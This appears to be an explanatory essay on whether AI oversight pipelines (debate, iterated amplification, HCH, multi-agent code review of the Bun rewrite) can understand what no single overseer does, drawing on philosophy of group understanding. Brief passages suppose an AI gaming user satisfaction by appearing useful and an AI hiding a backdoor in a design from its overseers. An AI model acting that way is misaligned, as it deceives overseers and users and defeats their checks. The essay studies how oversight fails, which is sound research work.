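# Whether oversight pipelines understand what no individual overseer understands

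## What is an oversight pipeline, and how can everyone in it miss the whole?

An oversight pipeline is an arrangement of people and AI systems that together judge what another AI has produced. Each overseer in it is a person, or an AI acting for a person, who judges part of the output. A company might use a pipeline to decide whether an AI-written program is fit to release, or a laboratory might use one to decide whether a new model is safe to deploy. The pipeline produces a verdict, such as "correct" or "safe", which can be right even if nobody in the pipeline understands the program or model.

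### Why AI output needs judges

Training an AI system means rewarding or correcting its behaviour, which requires some way to tell good behaviour from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this training signal can come from. In the board game Go, the rules determine who won, so a computer can supply the signal. For labelling a photograph, a person can give the right answer or judge the AI's. The paper calls tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network "beyond human scale". One person can neither do them nor understand enough of the situation to judge how well an AI did them. For such tasks, developers tend to use a proxy they can measure. User satisfaction, for instance, is a fair proxy for benefit to society until a system learns to maximise it, after which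 appearing useful may raise satisfaction more than being useful does.

The same need arises again after training, when someone has to decide whether to rely on a particular output. Sometimes the output is short, but the material it is based on is hard to check. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of a group statement in which an AI combines the opinions of 1,000 people. Anyone can read the statement, but to check it, a person would have to make sure that the AI had not invented any of those opinions.

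In software, the main problem is the volume of code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. They also counted the comments that human reviewers left on pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. This is only suggestive evidence of weaker review, since a reviewer can read closely without commenting. But Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviewing of the others.

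Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Three arrangements come up repeatedly below, and they differ in how much each participant can see.

### Who sees what

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that the two take turns making short statements and that a human then decide which gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge sees one line of argument, but the full reason for the answer is the tree of all arguments and counter-arguments, which Irving and colleagues describe as "too large to show to a human". When the question or the answer is itself too large, the debaters reveal small pieces of it. Experimenters often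 compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions that AI.

An example from Irving and colleagues shows how little a judge may need to check. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to about a million. The first debater states a total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent points to that half. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about twenty halvings, the dispute is only about whether a single number is prime. The judge does some addition and subtraction, tests that number, and learns which debater to believe about the original total. In theory, this result is quite general. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number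 of places in a debate that a judge must look at need only grow logarithmically with the size of the problem.

Iterated amplification trains an AI to imitate a person who has copies of the previous version of the AI as helpers, and then repeats the process. To answer a question, the person asks the copies subquestions one at a time, reads each reply, and then writes an answer. The AI trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, which makes it a better helper for the next round. If the question is about a hundred-page design document, the person need only read small extracts from it. Christiano and colleagues note that the finished AI will generally not follow the breakdown into subquestions used in training, so even a person who remembered every step would not know from those steps how the AI reaches its answers.

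This method is based on factored cognition, the idea of solving a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks that people can do without seeing the whole. The research organisation Ought explains it with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand out up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, which adds 10,000 more, and so on. The idealised tree is called HCH. Ought describes the contributors as people "who don't know the big picture", and this is intentional.

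Human-AI review chains, in which one AI writes, other AIs review, and a person monitors the process and approves the result, are already in daily use. One large, well-documented case is Bun, an Anthropic-owned program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating its 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude working at once. For each batch, one copy wrote the code, two more looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed lines but not the writer's reasoning. Sumner monitored the output, read much of the old and new code side by side, ran a test suite with about a million checks, and merged just over a million added lines.

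Code review has traditionally relied on the assumption that every change has an identifiable person behind it who can understand, explain and maintain it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, identifies this as the assumption that AI-written changes call into question. Sumner answers that Bun's translation was mechanical, so anyone who understands the old code understands the new code. That is a fair reply for a translation, but it would not help with a program that has no older version.

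### A correct verdict, a pipeline that can answer, a person who grasps

A pipeline of any of these kinds may achieve three things, and the word "oversight" tends to blur them.

An oversight pipeline can provide three different things. The first is a correct verdict, such as "safe" for an output that is safe. The second is the ability to answer new questions about the output. A pipeline with this ability could correctly say what would happen if the number of users doubled, though perhaps no participant could do so alone. Philosophers dispute whether that counts as understanding by the group. The third is a person who grasps the output. In the debate about primes, the judge reaches a correct verdict but grasps very little. The judge couldn't answer a question about the primes up to two million, while the judge and debaters together could hold a second debate and find out.

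Philosophers distinguish understanding something from knowing that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who knows that it is raining but knows almost nothing else about rain. Understanding has to do with connections. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorises facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot but understands little. It also quotes Stephen Grimm's suggestion that what we understand is something like a system, with parts "that depend upon one another in various ways".

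Someone who understands a system can do things that the memorising student cannot, and these abilities serve as tests. They can explain how the system works and why it takes the form it does. They can predict what else would change if one part changed. They can find errors, because they notice when a part does not fit the rest. They can also extend what they know to new cases, as a good car mechanic can make sense of an unfamiliar type of engine. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa grants that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", no different in kind from those in ordinary knowledge. The tests are useful even if he is right, because they measure only what a person can do.

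They are also more reliable than asking people whether they understand. Psychologists such as Frank Keil have found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but turn out to be quite wrong. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI laboratories therefore resemble an oral examination. The people responsible for a piece of work explain what it does, what it depends on and how it fails, without using an AI to produce the answers, and the auditors may depart from their agenda to follow up a weak answer. The proposal allows understanding to be spread across a team, provided that each important aspect has at least one person who can explain it. The method still lacks real-world testing.

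Understanding is particularly difficult for pipelines because they rely on reports, in which one overseer examines a part and tells the next what they concluded. Telling works well for knowledge. If you tell me that the train leaves at 4:15, I now know it too. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass between people this way, and others have added that it is a skill, which nobody acquires just by hearing about it. Grimm disagrees, at least for easy cases. If a friend is late, "traffic" is a complete explanation for a listener who already knows about cars and roads. But even on Grimm's view, the listener needs the right background, and a person at the top of a pipeline who receives a list of approvals may have none.

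### Twenty reviewers and 190 pairs

Suppose that an AI writes a program of 40,000 lines, and that 20 reviewers each carefully read and approve a different 2,000 of them, so that every line is reviewed. The 20 parts form 190 pairs, and no reviewer has read both parts of any pair. Of the roughly 800 million pairs of lines in the program, about 95% are split between two reviewers.

In most of these pairs, the two parts don't affect each other, and good programmers divide software to keep it that way. But one bad pair can make the whole system unsafe. Suppose part 4 deletes a customer's records on request and relies on the code that sent the request to check for permission. Part 15 passes on requests from the website and relies on the code that receives them to do the check. Both are ordinary ways to write software, so each part's reviewer approves it. But neither part checks for permission,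 so any visitor to the website can delete any customer's records.

With this flaw in place, the pipeline has none of the three achievements. All twenty verdicts on the parts may be defensible, but the verdict on the program is wrong. Without the flaw, the same twenty approvals would amount to a correct verdict on the program, though not a very reassuring one, since the reviewers would have approved either way. The other two achievements would still be missing. No reviewer grasps the program, because each has read only a twentieth of it. Nor could the pipeline produce an answer to the question of what happens when a logged-out visitor sends a deletion request. Two reviewers have the necessary facts, but nobody has the job of working out which two to ask, or of recombination, which means combining the answers about the parts into a judgement on the whole. Hiring 190 more reviewers to read one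 pair of parts each would mean reading 760,000 lines, 19 times the length of the program, and would still leave 1,140 groups of three parts that nobody had read together.

The Bun rewrite produced bugs of this kind. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and failed after it, all since fixed. In one, the AI had left a temporary value of 64 where the old code used a much larger number. The new code also inherited a small counting error at the edge of a table from the old code. With the lower value, ordinary projects could reach that edge, and the program crashed. In another, package names appeared as clickable links whose invisible ending included a backslash. The links and the coloured text each followed a sensible rule, but the code that handles coloured text treated the link's backslash as its own and printed a stray letter, so "oxfmt" came out as "oxfmtr".

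An overseer with a narrow view can sometimes catch such a flaw. In the same project, an AI reviewer that saw only the changed lines pointed out that they released memory an outside library would go on using. It could do this because it was familiar with the library's behaviour. The reviewer of part 4 has no such familiarity with part 15, which the AI has only just written.

### Questions that nobody asked

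A verdict is of limited use for safety because it covers only the question that was asked. Each of the 20 reviewers answered whether their part was sound, but nobody asked which part checks for permission. A person who understood the program would probably have thought to ask, because tracing a deletion request from the website to the database leads past the point where the check should be. A pipeline that can answer new questions would also have given the right answer, but only if somebody had asked.

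Debate partly addresses this by rewarding an opponent for finding problems. Irving and colleagues expect that if one debater proposes an answer with bad consequences, the other can warn the judge while most of the answer stays hidden. This depends on the debate working as intended and the judge counting the warning as relevant. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, stresses the gap between what people ask for and what they want. Debaters need some idea of a person's values to know which arguments to raise. If the question is whether a program meets its written specification, an opponent gains little by describing a harm that the specification left out.

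The stakes are highest when the output under review is a safety assessment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider AI agents that research whether the next, more capable model is safe to deploy. Each study might be right within its stated uncertainty while the overall assessment is badly overconfident, because the studies share an assumption that no reviewer of a single study had reason to question. In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes, and they can be fixed then, as Bun's developers could fix a stray letter after the merge. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a mistaken safety assessment may lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

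## Can a group understand what none of its members understands?

None of the 20 reviewers in the earlier example understood the program, but that doesn't mean the group couldn't. Groups regularly do things no member could do alone, and people naturally say that a laboratory or a committee understands a problem. Philosophers disagree about whether this is ever literally true. One of the cases they discuss most comes from the navy.

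### Fixing a ship's position

In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on the bridges of US Navy ships. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how the crew of one large ship, the *Palau*, worked out the ship's position. For most of a voyage, one person can do this alone. Near a port, the calculations may be more than any individual can manage, so a team of up to ten people takes over, usually working out a new position every three minutes.

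For each position, or fix, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship measure the bearings of three landmarks (their angles from north) using a sight mounted on a compass scale. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each angle on a protractor and draws a line through the landmark on the chart. The ship must be somewhere on that line. Two lines give a position, and the third is a check. If it passes well away from the point where the other two cross, at least one bearing is wrong.

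The sailors who take the bearings don't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the landmarks. The chart combines their work, so an error in one part shows up as a conflict with the others. The 20 code reviewers had nothing that combined their work in this way. The sailors' knowledge also overlaps, because they start with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move up towards plotting. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, quotes the conclusion that the way knowledge is spread across the team makes it "very robust in the face of individual component failure".

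*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) examines what the team did after a sudden failure. As the ship was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass, which the bearing takers had used to find north. They could now measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To turn this into a true bearing, somebody had to add the magnetic compass reading, a correction for the ship's own magnetism, and a correction for the difference between magnetic and true north. If the compass reads 10 degrees and the corrections are 2 and 14 degrees, the ship is heading 26 degrees east of true north, and a landmark 90 degrees to the right of the bow has a true bearing of 116 degrees. Each sum is easy, but every fix needed three of them while the ship kept moving.

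The plotter and the recorder tried different ways of doing the sums and sharing them out, each adapting to what the other had just done. After a rather chaotic period, they settled into a stable division of the work. Nobody had designed it for the team, though in hindsight a designer might have chosen it. Hutchins found that some of the new arrangement came from deliberate thought, but that the division of labour came largely from these small adjustments.

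Hutchins argues from cases like this that a navigation team has cognitive properties different from those of its members. This is the central claim of distributed cognition, the study of thinking carried out by people and tools together. Button (1997) admired the fieldwork but did not accept the theory. His review of *Cognition in the Wild* described it as in effect two books "uneasily moored alongside one another": an engaging account of navigation and a call for cognitive science to expand into social life.

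The navigation team found a method that none of its members had planned, but groups can find good methods with very little understanding. Theiner's *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition* describes experiments on golden shiners, small fish that prefer shade. A single shiner does only slightly better than chance at staying in moving patches of shade, because it can't tell in which direction the water gets darker. It only swims more slowly where it is dark. But shiners also stay close to their neighbours, so when a few reach shade and slow down, the rest of the shoal swings round into it. Larger shoals do this more accurately. The shoal can track shade, which no member can do alone, yet few people would say that it understands anything about light. So a group doesn't understand something merely because it has a useful ability that its members lack.

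### What the members know between them

Another possibility is that a group understands whatever follows from its members' combined knowledge. Logicians call this "distributed knowledge" and define it precisely in epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge.

Suppose that Alice knows that p is true, Bob knows that if p is true then q is true, and nobody knows q. There are four possible situations, since p and q may each be true or false. Alice can rule out the two in which p is false, but not the one in which p is true and q is false. Bob can rule out only that one. In epistemic logic, a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation that the person can't rule out. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if it is true in every situation that remains when the members pool everything they can rule out. For Alice and Bob, only the situation in which p and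 q are both true remains, so they have distributed knowledge of q. Formally, a group has distributed knowledge of q if q is true throughout the intersection of the sets R<sub>i</sub>, where R<sub>i</sub> is the set of situations that member i can't rule out.

By this definition, the 20 reviewers had distributed knowledge of the flaw they missed. The reviewers of parts 4 and 15 together knew enough to deduce it, but nobody did. Organisations have missed real dangers in a similar way.

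Distributed knowledge falls short of understanding because it depends only on what follows from the members' knowledge, and nobody has to work out what follows. Alice and Bob have distributed knowledge of q even if they never meet. The standard definition also treats everyone as a perfect reasoner, so people who know the axioms of a mathematical theory count as knowing everything the axioms imply, including theorems no one will ever prove. Distributed knowledge is therefore an upper limit on what a group could work out from what its members know, and the group could usually work out far less.

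### Boyd's two garages

In *Group Understanding*, Boyd (2021) compares two ways of applying the requirements for individual understanding to groups. To understand why something is the case, a person must at least have the fact and the reasons for it in mind, be right about them, and grasp how the reasons support the fact. On a deflationary account, a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members do. On an inflationary account, a group's understanding does not depend solely on that of its members, so a group might understand something that none of them does.

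A group can fail to understand something even when every member understands it, which is a problem for the deflationary account, although that account is simpler. Boyd imagines two historians, Celine and Tamika. Celine thinks Rome fell because of barbarian invasions, and Tamika thinks it fell because of corruption. In Boyd's story, either would have been enough to topple the empire, so both historians are partly right and each has some understanding of the fall. But as a pair they can't agree on an explanation, and anyone who consulted them would probably end up confused.

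Majority voting can also give different results depending on whether members vote on each cause or on the whole explanation. Suppose an event P has two causes, Q and R, and a group must recognise both to understand it. One member believes that P happened because of Q, another that it happened because of R, and a third that it happened because of both. Two of the three accept each cause, so if the group's view is whatever the majority accepts about each cause, the group has the full explanation. But only one member believes the full explanation, so a vote on it would fail.

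The inflationary account avoids these difficulties but faces what Boyd calls the problem of distributed grasping. If understanding requires a grasp of how things fit together, and no member has that grasp, it is hard to see how the group could have it. Boyd answers by comparing it to a physical grasp. Four friends on a riverbank hold a rope and together can pull a man out of a strong current, though none of them could hold the rope alone. Boyd suggests that a group can grasp an idea in a similar way. The fact and the reasons for it must be represented somewhere in the group. The group's grasp then consists in the members' reliance on one another, with each recognising that they are contributing to a shared goal they couldn't reach alone.

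Boyd illustrates this with two imaginary garages, whose specialists in brakes, wheels, engines and so on are equally skilled. At Dependable Autobody, each car passes from one specialist to the next, and they trust one another's work. At Dysfunctional Autobody, the mechanics don't get along, work in no particular order and keep rechecking what the others have done. They still fix the cars, but more slowly. A car might then come in with an odd noise caused by a combination of faults in the brakes and the wheel alignment. Boyd argues that the staff at Dependable could find the cause by talking to one another, then explain it to the owner and warn that it might happen again. The staff at Dysfunctional might silence the noise without knowing what caused it. Boyd concludes that Dependable understands how to fix cars, although no one who works there understands the whole job.

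One objection is that Dependable only produces understanding, as a panel of experts might in a person who consults them. Boyd replies that the person who consults the panel ends up understanding, but no one does in the garage's case, so any understanding must belong to the group. This reply won't persuade anyone who doubts that there is any.

For oversight, the bigger difficulty is that mutual reliance can cause a failure. The 20 code reviewers shared a goal, knew that they couldn't review the whole program alone and trusted one another to do their parts. They seem to have relied on one another as Boyd requires, and they missed the flaw. The staff at Dependable do better because the brake specialist and the alignment specialist talk about the noise. Rechecking slows down Dysfunctional, but it is also much of what an oversight pipeline is for. Boyd could say that the reviewers fail the other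 condition, because the group represented the two facts that added up to the flaw but never the flaw itself. But Boyd deliberately leaves open what it takes for a group to represent something, and for a pipeline that is the hardest part.

### A planet of neurons and a school of climate sceptics

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, reaches a similar conclusion without asking what a grasp is. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge whether they understand something by what they can do. Delarivière therefore defines understanding something as having enough abilities such as explaining it and answering what-if questions about it, rather than treating those abilities only as tests of understanding. On this view, a group can obviously display understanding, and the question is whether the abilities belong to the group or only to its members.

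Delarivière answers this question with a test adapted from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We treat something as a thinker when we can predict or explain its behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs, goals and ways of solving problems. Two extreme cases show how the test applies to groups. In one, a random collection of people, including some experts, take turns adding their own answers to a single exam paper. Some answers will be excellent, but treating the group as one thinker doesn't help us predict them, because the paper is a jumble. In the other, every inhabitant of a planet acts as one neuron in an expert's brain, and the planet fills in an exam paper. The planet behaves just as the expert would, so Delarivière sees no good reason to credit the expert with understanding but not the planet. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar case in 1978 to argue against crediting such a system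 with a mind, and John Searle raised the same worry with his Chinese room, in which a person follows rules for answering in a language they don't know.

Most groups lie somewhere in between. If a class answers by majority vote, "the class believes" is just short for "most members believe", even if the answers are consistent enough to look like those of one thinker. Saying that the group believes something becomes more than shorthand as its answers get harder to trace to what particular members believe. Tracing is easy when one member answers all the theoretical questions and another does the exercises. It is harder when the group divides each question into subtasks, and harder still when the answer emerges from a long exchange between members. Delarivière does not claim that any existing group passes the test.

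Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, puts more weight on commitment. On this account, understanding something means having good reason to endorse an adequate and intelligible theory, model or map of it. Endorsing a theory means regarding it as good enough to rely on in finding out about the world. Someone can accept a theory without endorsing it, for example by using astrology for an evening to entertain dinner guests.

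Malfatti's main example is a group of science teachers who privately deny that people are changing the climate. Their school asks them to run an information desk about climate change. They study the evidence and agree that, as a group, they should follow the scientific community. Each can explain the standard theory and answer a student who asks what difference it makes to cycle to school, but none of them endorses it. Malfatti argues that the group does endorse the theory, because it is bound to it as long as the evidence stays the same, and nobody may present a different view in the group's name. Malfatti concludes that the group understands climate change even though none of its members does.

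The example shows that a group can have a commitment that no member shares, but not that it can grasp something no member grasps. Malfatti concedes in a note that every teacher understands the theory itself, and suggests changing the story so that the group can do things its members can't, as in Boyd's garage. The difference matters for oversight because a student can put a hard question to any one of the teachers and get a good answer, while a pipeline whose members have each seen a small part may have no member who can answer it.

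### Many people and no group mind

Ludwig (2015) takes the opposing view in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, accepting that groups achieve things their members can't but denying that this gives any reason to believe in a group that thinks. Ludwig argues mainly against a 2010 paper by Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone, which argued that groups literally solve problems and remember things.

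The argument begins with grammar. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us gave a separate performance, as at an audition, or that each of us had a part in a single performance. Neither meaning requires an additional singer called "we". Similarly, "we lifted a piano" means that each of us helped to lift it, although none of us could have lifted it alone. Ludwig holds that "we solved the problem" means only that there was one solution and each of us intentionally contributed to it.

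A group's success at a task doesn't show that the group itself thinks. In one experiment that Theiner and colleagues cite, each person in a network had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours. The groups usually succeeded, and did so faster when people could see only their immediate neighbours. A single person would have to plan and backtrack to solve such a problem. Ludwig points out that if we inferred from this that the group was thinking, we would also have to infer that four people who lift a piano form a giant with enormous biceps.

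Theiner and colleagues also relied on a parity principle, under which a group is thinking if it does something that we would call thinking if it went on in one person's head. Ludwig argues that the principle fails on either of two readings. If the group only has to produce the same results from the same starting information, the principle ignores what happens in between, which matters to whether something is intelligent. If the group has to go through the same process, we must already know whether that process is a kind of thinking, and imagining it inside a head doesn't help us find out.

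Ludwig applies this to a team that can assemble a radio although no member knows all the steps. The members' skills and the ways they prompt one another explain the result completely. If nobody has the whole solution in mind, it may be spread across the team, as the design of a house may be spread across separate blueprints for each floor, but that doesn't put it in an additional mind belonging to the group. Ludwig also imagines three people who solve a problem together by each working on it for a lifetime, each taking over where the last stopped. They are never all alive at the same time, so it would be odd to say that the group was thinking.

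Ludwig would probably say something similar about the *Palau*. When a group gets better at a task through a mechanism that nobody intended, Ludwig says that it has improved but has not learned how to do the task better. The sailors were at least trying to work out the ship's position, unlike people who unintentionally wear efficient paths across a lawn. In Ludwig's terms, the sailors solved a problem together, but we need not suppose that the team had thoughts of its own.

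Ludwig grants that a group could in principle have a mind and claims only that the usual examples give no evidence of one, so Delarivière's planet is not a counterexample. The argument has more force against Boyd, who infers that the garage must have the understanding because no mechanic has it. Ludwig can reply that there are only the mechanics' partial understandings and some good conversations, with no further understanding to attribute to the garage.

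### Understanding as a useful fiction

Even if groups don't literally understand things, people often say they do. Khalifa and Goldberg (2025), in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, propose that such statements are loose talk and should be used as a convenient approximation. On their view, saying that neuroscientists as a community understand how hunger affects aggression conveys that at least one neuroscientist understands it, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated it in the way the community expects, usually by publishing. This is a form of fictionalism, because it holds that such statements can be useful and appropriate without being literally true.

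Khalifa and Goldberg hold that a group can understand something when only one member does. They accept that astronomers as a community understood the orbits of the planets in 1543, when Copernicus published the theory that the planets go round the sun, although most astronomers rejected it. They recognise that this sounds strange, and explain that the statement normally suggests that the understanding is available to other members. A speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding that few astronomers appreciated it at the time.

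People who deny that groups can understand things still accept that one person's understanding depends on others. In a recent review article, one paragraph on hunger and aggression draws on 12 publications with 67 co-authors. One of these publications reports experiments on zebra finches. The researchers took their hypotheses from earlier work on other animals, their sampling technique from a study of rats, and their instruments from commercial suppliers. A scientist who understands the subject depends on all these people. But this dependence doesn't create a group that understands, any more than reading a thermometer makes a person share knowledge of the room temperature with its manufacturer.

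Khalifa and Goldberg also consider research that nobody reads. The philosopher Alexander Bird had argued that machines can add to scientific knowledge by collecting data, analysing them and publishing the results without any human taking part. Khalifa and Goldberg compare this to a laboratory thermometer that posts its readings on a website. If no one on the team ever looks at either, the team is in a position to know the temperature but doesn't know it. They argue that an algorithm that discovers causes likewise puts people in a position to understand, but nobody understands until somebody takes up the result. They add that somebody should be accountable when such a system goes wrong, and that the system itself is not.

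Their argument covers whole scientific fields and leaves open what to say about small groups such as laboratories. They also claim only that fictionalism does at least as well as its rivals. But if the argument does apply to pipelines, nobody should say that a pipeline understands a program unless at least one person understands it.

### Which disagreements matter to a pipeline

Suppose a coordinator joins the 20 reviewers and knows which parts each of them has read. Someone asks what happens when a logged-out visitor sends a deletion request. The coordinator brings together the reviewers of parts 4 and 15, who work out that the records would be deleted. Suppose also that the team answers every other question about the program equally well, although nobody on the team, including the coordinator, ever understands all of it.

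On Boyd's view, this team understands the program, much as Dependable understands cars. Delarivière would agree that the team has the abilities, but might call "the team understands" a shorthand here, since it is easy to see which reviewers supplied each answer. The phrase would be less of a shorthand for a tree of thousands of people who each work for a few minutes. Malfatti would also require the team to be committed, on good evidence, to some account of how the program works. Ludwig would see 21 people answering questions together. On the deflationary account and on Khalifa and Goldberg's, the team does not understand the program, because nobody on it does.

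Much of this disagreement is verbal. All these philosophers could accept the same description of what the team does and would predict the same answers from it. Delarivière says that a group whose understanding is its own need not function differently from one whose understanding reduces to that of its members. The difference lies in which description explains more. Testing the team's answers could not settle whether there is also a group mind, though that question may matter to metaphysics and perhaps to whom we blame for a mistake.

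The story assumed that such a team could exist, but whether it could is a factual question. Someone had to ask about logged-out visitors, and the coordinator had to see that parts 4 and 15 were relevant. If this takes a person with an overview, a pipeline without such a person should do fairly well on questions people put to it and badly at noticing problems nobody has raised. If good organisation is enough, it should do well at both. An experimenter could test this by hiding flaws that each span two parts of a program, then comparing a team that has only a coordinator with one that has a member who has studied the whole design. The *Palau*'s crew coped with a failure they had no procedure for, which is encouraging, but they had overlapping knowledge, a chart that exposed bad bearings and a harbour they could see.

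The accounts also suggest different outcomes when someone leaves. If a pipeline's abilities depend on one person who understands the program, it should lose many of those abilities when that person leaves, even if the replacement is equally skilled. If the abilities depend on how the members work together, replacing any one member should do less damage, provided the newcomer learns whom to ask.

Boyd's historians, Celine and Tamika, might each pass an individual examination and still give an outsider no usable answer. Examining members one at a time may therefore fail to show how well a group can explain its work, which suggests that the group's understanding is not just that of its members. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose require that each important aspect of the work have at least one person who can explain it. The 20 reviewers could meet that standard for all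 20 parts of the program and still miss the flaw, unless the auditors also treated the way the parts fit together as an aspect.

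## Could enough people with small tasks match what an AI knows?

The *Palau*'s navigation team was small, and its members knew a lot about one another's work. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped propose iterated amplification, wondered what a far larger group could do if its members knew almost nothing about one another's work. If such a group could find out whatever an AI knows, the AI could hide nothing important from it, even though each member saw only a tiny part. The idealised version of this group is a tree of people called HCH. The name stands for "humans consulting HCH" and contains itself because each person in the tree has a tree of their own to consult.

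### A tree of 111,111 people

Suppose that in Ought's thought experiment you must decide whether a 40,000-line program is safe to release. Each person has 15 minutes and can put up to ten subquestions to fast copies of themselves, down to five levels below you. Those levels hold 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people, for a total of 111,111 including you. Together they do about 27,800 hours of work, which would take one person roughly 14 years full-time. Nine tenths of the work happens on the bottom level, where people cannot ask subquestions.

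You might start by asking what a visitor to the website can make the program do. The reply lists several kinds of request, including one that deletes a customer's records. You then ask whether a deletion request from someone who isn't logged in would succeed. The copy who gets this question asks which parts of the program handle such a request and whether any of them checks permission, again without reading the program. The answers expose the flaw that the 20 reviewers missed.

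Each of those reviewers had a piece of the text. In the tree, people split up the question instead, so a subquestion can be about two distant parts of the program at once. But somebody still has to think of the right subquestion, and you see little of the work below you. You write ten questions and read ten short replies, with a minute and a half for each question and its reply. Every reply rests on about 2,800 hours of work by 11,111 people, whose questions to one another you never see. If they find nothing wrong, your only evidence is the ten replies saying so.

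In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano calls the tree the best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a problematic one. In the version above, called weak HCH, people only send questions down and answers up. Christiano usually has a stronger version in mind, according to Zhu's (2018) *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. In strong HCH, people can also message one another directly and keep notes in a shared memory, which lets the group carry out any computation that a computer could. Zhu adds that the boxes in the tree should contain cautious AI assistants instead of people.

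### What a universal overseer would know

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tries to define what it would mean for an overseer to know everything an AI knows. He offers the definition as a first attempt and expects better ones to replace it.

The definition needs a way to specify what each side believes. For the overseer, Christiano asks it questions and takes the answers as its beliefs. This doesn't work for the AI, which might answer dishonestly or might not be built to answer questions, so he considers many ways of attributing beliefs to a computation. For example, if a chess program makes a surprising move, we can assume that it is trying to win and work out what it would have to believe for the move to make sense. Or if a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, we can say it knows that the number is prime.

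A universal overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to the AI. Christiano defines "reasonable" only informally, but the method must not work out the answers itself and then credit the AI with knowing them. A program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know that Fermat's last theorem is true, even though it answers correctly when someone asks whether it is.

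It would be too strict to require the overseer to be more accurate than the AI on every question. Even someone who has all your beliefs plus one additional true fact will sometimes do worse than you. If they learn that a friend took an umbrella this morning, they will think rain more likely, and then the day may stay dry. Christiano therefore brings in an observer and asks whose estimates the observer would follow. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E<sub>1</sub> for the overseer's and E<sub>2</sub> for those ascribed to the AI. Then E<sub>1</sub> dominates E<sub>2</sub> if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

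E[X | Φ(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>)] = E[E<sub>1</sub>[X] | Φ(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>)].

Whatever the observer learns about the overseer's and the AI's beliefs, the observer's estimate of X equals the observer's best guess at the overseer's estimate of X. A suitable fact is one that is simple to define and meets a technical condition meant to prevent paradoxes when X depends on the beliefs themselves.

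For example, let X be 1 if a program has a security hole and 0 if it doesn't, so that the expected value of X is the probability of a hole. If the observer learns that the overseer says 70% and the AI says 20%, the observer's estimate must be 70%. If the observer learns only that the AI says 20%, and on that basis thinks the overseer is equally likely to say 50% or 70%, the observer's estimate must be 60%. The AI's opinion can count as evidence only if the overseer has already taken it into account.

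No single overseer could dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. The overseer therefore has to grow with the AI. An overseeing system is universal if every computation is dominated by a version of the system only somewhat larger than that computation. In the discussion below his post, Christiano says he is aiming for the kind of result where a tree dominates a smaller tree if its budget is some fixed multiple of the smaller tree's.

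Universality would largely solve the problem of questions that nobody asked. Suppose the overseer scores each possible action by how much good it expects the action to do, and the AI learns to choose the highest-scoring action. If the AI knows that its design for a computer contains a working backdoor, a universal overseer knows this too and gives the design a low score. Nobody has to think to ask about backdoors, because asking how good the design is overall is enough. This is a stronger ability than answering the questions people happen to raise. But the person at the top could receive a score that reflects everything the AI knows without understanding any of the reasons for it.

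### Twitching eyes and simulated atoms

Whether HCH would be universal is an open question, which Christiano explores through examples. In most of them, the AI is found by searching many possible programs for one that correctly answers historical questions. People then use it on new questions. Even if nobody knows how it works, its record is a good reason to trust it, so an overseer can't dismiss its methods as too strange to follow.

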